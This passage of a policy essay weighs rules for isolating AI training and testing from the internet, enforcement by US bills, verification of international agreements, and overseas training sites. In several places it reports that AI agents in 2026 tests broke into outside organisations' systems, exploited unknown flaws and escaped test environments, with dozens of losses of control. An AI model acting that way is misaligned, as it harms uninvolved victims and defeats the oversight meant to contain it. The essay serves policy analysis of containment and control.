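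A rule based on the type of work could ban live internet access during reinforcement learning and hacking tests. This kind of rule is the easiest to inspect, because inspectors could test outgoing traffic, map connections and check records of storage media carried in or out. But the work is hard to define, and a developer could call a training run "internal deployment" to avoid the ban. A regulator would also need to allow some supervised live tests on websites whose owners had agreed.

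Finally, a rule could ban unauthorised access to outside systems and let developers choose how to prevent it, as the White House accord does. Developers with better ideas than an air gap could use them, and the rule would cover models that serve the public. Inspectors would examine logs, investigate incidents and run drills of the automatic stop. But they would often arrive after the harm was done, and some victims would never know they had a reason to complain.

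| Trigger | OpenAI's hacking test in July | OpenAI's training run in September | Public booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Covered if the rule includes tests | Covered if the model is above the threshold | Can't be isolated; needs other safeguards |
| Tested ability | Covered only if an earlier test had shown the danger | Covered if an earlier test had shown the danger | Can't be isolated; needs other safeguards |
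| Type of work | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Result | Covered after the break-in | Covered after the first unauthorised contact | Covered after the harm |

The best choice is probably to combine a ban on live internet access in reinforcement learning and hacking tests with penalties for unauthorised access. The ban would have prevented much of the known harm in 2026, if inspectors had confirmed that the tests were offline. A low computing threshold could exempt university projects and small companies from it. The penalties would cover released models and any work not named in the ban.

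### Who would enforce it

Several American proposals would give the government some of the necessary powers, though they differ in how directly they deal with isolation:

- The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the most direct. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new federal department could inspect advanced models and order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which makes it much harder to pass.
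- A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws. If Congress weakened the duty of care during negotiations, developers could end up with fewer obligations than they have now.
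- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write standards for risks that include agents escaping from test environments. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* adds that independent auditors would check developers' safeguards before a release.
- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic wants independent evaluators to report a serious danger within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the model's release. This is too slow to contain agents that are already attacking someone.
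- A Senate bill, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's buying power. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* explains that large AI suppliers would have to report how they prevent theft of weights, and recertify this at least every 90 days. They would have to report these measures, but the bill wouldn't set a minimum level of isolation.

Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. He thinks both parties might support making companies protect their weights from China before they train more powerful models. Such a law could lead to isolated sites even if its supporters cared only about theft.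 Wiblin is campaigning for stronger rules, so his estimate of their chances may be optimistic.

### Arguments over a mandatory rule

The best argument for a rule is that outsiders bear much of the harm. A developer that leaves a connection open saves time and money, while the organisation its agents break into has to clean up. The victims in 2026 had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Victims can sue, as opponents of a rule can point out, but only if they notice the break-in, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its tests had noticed. Small victims may also find a lawsuit against an AI company too expensive.

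A rule would also help a developer that wants to isolate its training but fears falling behind rivals. Adler objected partly because a company would bear the burden alone. If every competitor had to work offline, the delay would not put one company at a disadvantage.

Companies could try to agree on limits without a law. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on model development until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. He proposes limiting models' capabilities rather than their network connections, but he is trying to solve the same problem of competition. A leading company also has a commercial interest in limits that stop others from overtaking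 it. An agreement between competitors would be easy to abandon and might raise antitrust questions, so a law would be more dependable.

A national law would still leave foreign rivals free to train AI at sites connected to the internet. This is a serious objection to a rule that slows research a lot. It is a much weaker objection to banning live internet access during hacking tests, because those tests need little from the internet.

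Some critics doubt that new isolation rules are necessary. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. He suggests that Congress could require incident reporting. His diagnosis fits the tests at Irregular, where nobody had checked an open connection. It fits what happened in July less well, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, although stricter limits on Artifactory's own connections would have helped. But if old standards would have prevented the incidents, the companies failed to follow them voluntarily, which is an argument for making them mandatory.

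Mandatory reporting would still be a useful first step, since it costs little and would give lawmakers better evidence. OpenAI created its own reporting framework in September and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. California alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

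The cost of isolation favours the largest companies because much of it doesn't depend on a company's size. If an isolated site, its web copy and its staff cost an extra $500 million, that would add 5% to the cost of a $10 billion training programme but 50% to that of a $1 billion one. Belfield argues that rules with a computing threshold would affect only companies that can already afford frontier training, and that compliance would be a small part of their costs. But he was writing about risk assessments, audits and reports as well as security, and full SL5 protection could cost far more than the other requirements. A government could reduce the disadvantage to smaller developers by funding a shared isolated site or offline web copy that they could rent.

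Closed sites are also harder for outsiders to examine. Researchers can't test a model from their own offices, and employees who work under government-style secrecy may hesitate to report a danger. A law can address both problems by letting a site operate only if it provides desks for independent evaluators and protected channels for whistleblowers. The law should also let evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, because a company could otherwise use isolation to hide embarrassing findings.

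A rule for training does not cover online models, which will eventually have far more opportunities to do harm. A law can cover both stages by requiring isolation before release, and permissions, monitoring and an automatic stop afterwards. If lawmakers regulated only the training site, developers might move risky experiments into internal deployment, so the second set of rules has to begin when staff start to use the model.

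### Disconnecting critical systems instead

Another proposal is to leave AI systems online and disconnect the public systems they could damage. Power stations, water plants and emergency services would run on networks with no path to the internet. This would protect them from criminals and foreign spies as well as from misbehaving models. It would also help against models with published weights and models trained abroad, which a domestic rule for training sites can't control.

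But there are far more public systems than frontier developers. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many with few staff, while Belfield estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 companies. Air gaps also need constant maintenance. Even classified networks leak by accident, and USB drives carried malware across the air gap at Natanz. Some public services need live connections, because hospitals exchange patient records and grid operators have to coordinate with their neighbours minute by minute.

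Disconnecting critical systems wouldn't have protected the victims in 2026, most of which ran websites or online services. The proposal makes most sense for controls that can cause physical damage, such as those for pumps and turbines. A water company could isolate its pumps, send readings out through a data diode and keep its billing online. Governments should do this whether or not they regulate training sites, because people already attack these controls.

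### Verifying an international agreement

Governments that agree to limit AI training would need to check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and check that a tested model is the right one. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras to ensure none leave. Most of the more technical methods need years of research.

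Isolated sites would make parts of inspection easier. If strong security keeps a model's weights inside one data centre, inspectors can monitor every copy there, whereas a stolen copy could run anywhere. A site with few connections also has fewer cables for inspectors to watch.

Scher and Thiergart find one use of network limits especially promising. Inspectors could divide chips into small groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out. Such a group could answer text questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Suppose that a trillion-parameter model needs two bytes per parameter for each exchange of corrections to its weights. Over a link of 1 megabit per second, one exchange would take

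8 × 2 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 16 million seconds,

or about 185 days. The same link could supply thousands of people with text. Even if compression reduced the data a thousandfold, an exchange would take more than four hours. That might be fast enough for new methods that exchange corrections only occasionally, so inspectors would have to review the limit as training methods improve.

A limit around a whole data centre doesn't work this way, because thousands of chips inside could still train a model together. An air gap can hide a forbidden training run from foreign governments. Inspectors therefore need to get inside, but a rival state's inspectors could be spies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They admit that building one would be difficult. Interviews and whistleblower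 programmes would be easier to start, though a government could punish people who talked.

Belfield proposes giving states a reason to accept inspections by making access to advanced chips depend on them. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification couldn't import the chips. This could work because only one to three companies control many steps in chip production. It would be less effective if a country learned to make good enough chips itself, or if developers needed far fewer of them.

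### Sites abroad

A training site in another country creates problems for both isolation and verification. Suppose an American developer builds one in a country that has not signed the agreement. The United States can give orders to the company, but the host government controls the land, the local police and probably the electricity supply. It could refuse to admit inspectors, or send its own officials into the building. The United States may also be unable to vet local builders and guards, and a link to researchers at home would have to cross several countries.

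The agreement would also need to specify which country is responsible for the site. Both the host country and the developer's home country should accept responsibility before the chips arrive. If only the host were responsible, a developer could avoid a strict rule at home by training abroad, while a home country with sole responsibility might promise inspections it had no power to arrange. The supplier should be able to stop deliveries if either government refuses an inspection.

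Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping track of chips rather than searching for secret data centres. With future chips, inspectors might be able to check each chip's approximate location by timing its responses to servers around the world, without learning what it is computing. They could then detect whether someone had moved the chip, provided that nobody had extracted the secret key that identifies it. They would still have to visit the site to check whether it was isolated.

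Keeping the most sensitive training at home would avoid many of these difficulties. As Brookings pointed out, training depends much less on location than serving users does, so the technical disadvantage would usually be small. But electricity and building permits may be easier to get abroad. A developer that wants fast service for foreign customers could put only released models abroad, but those weights would still be within the host government's reach.
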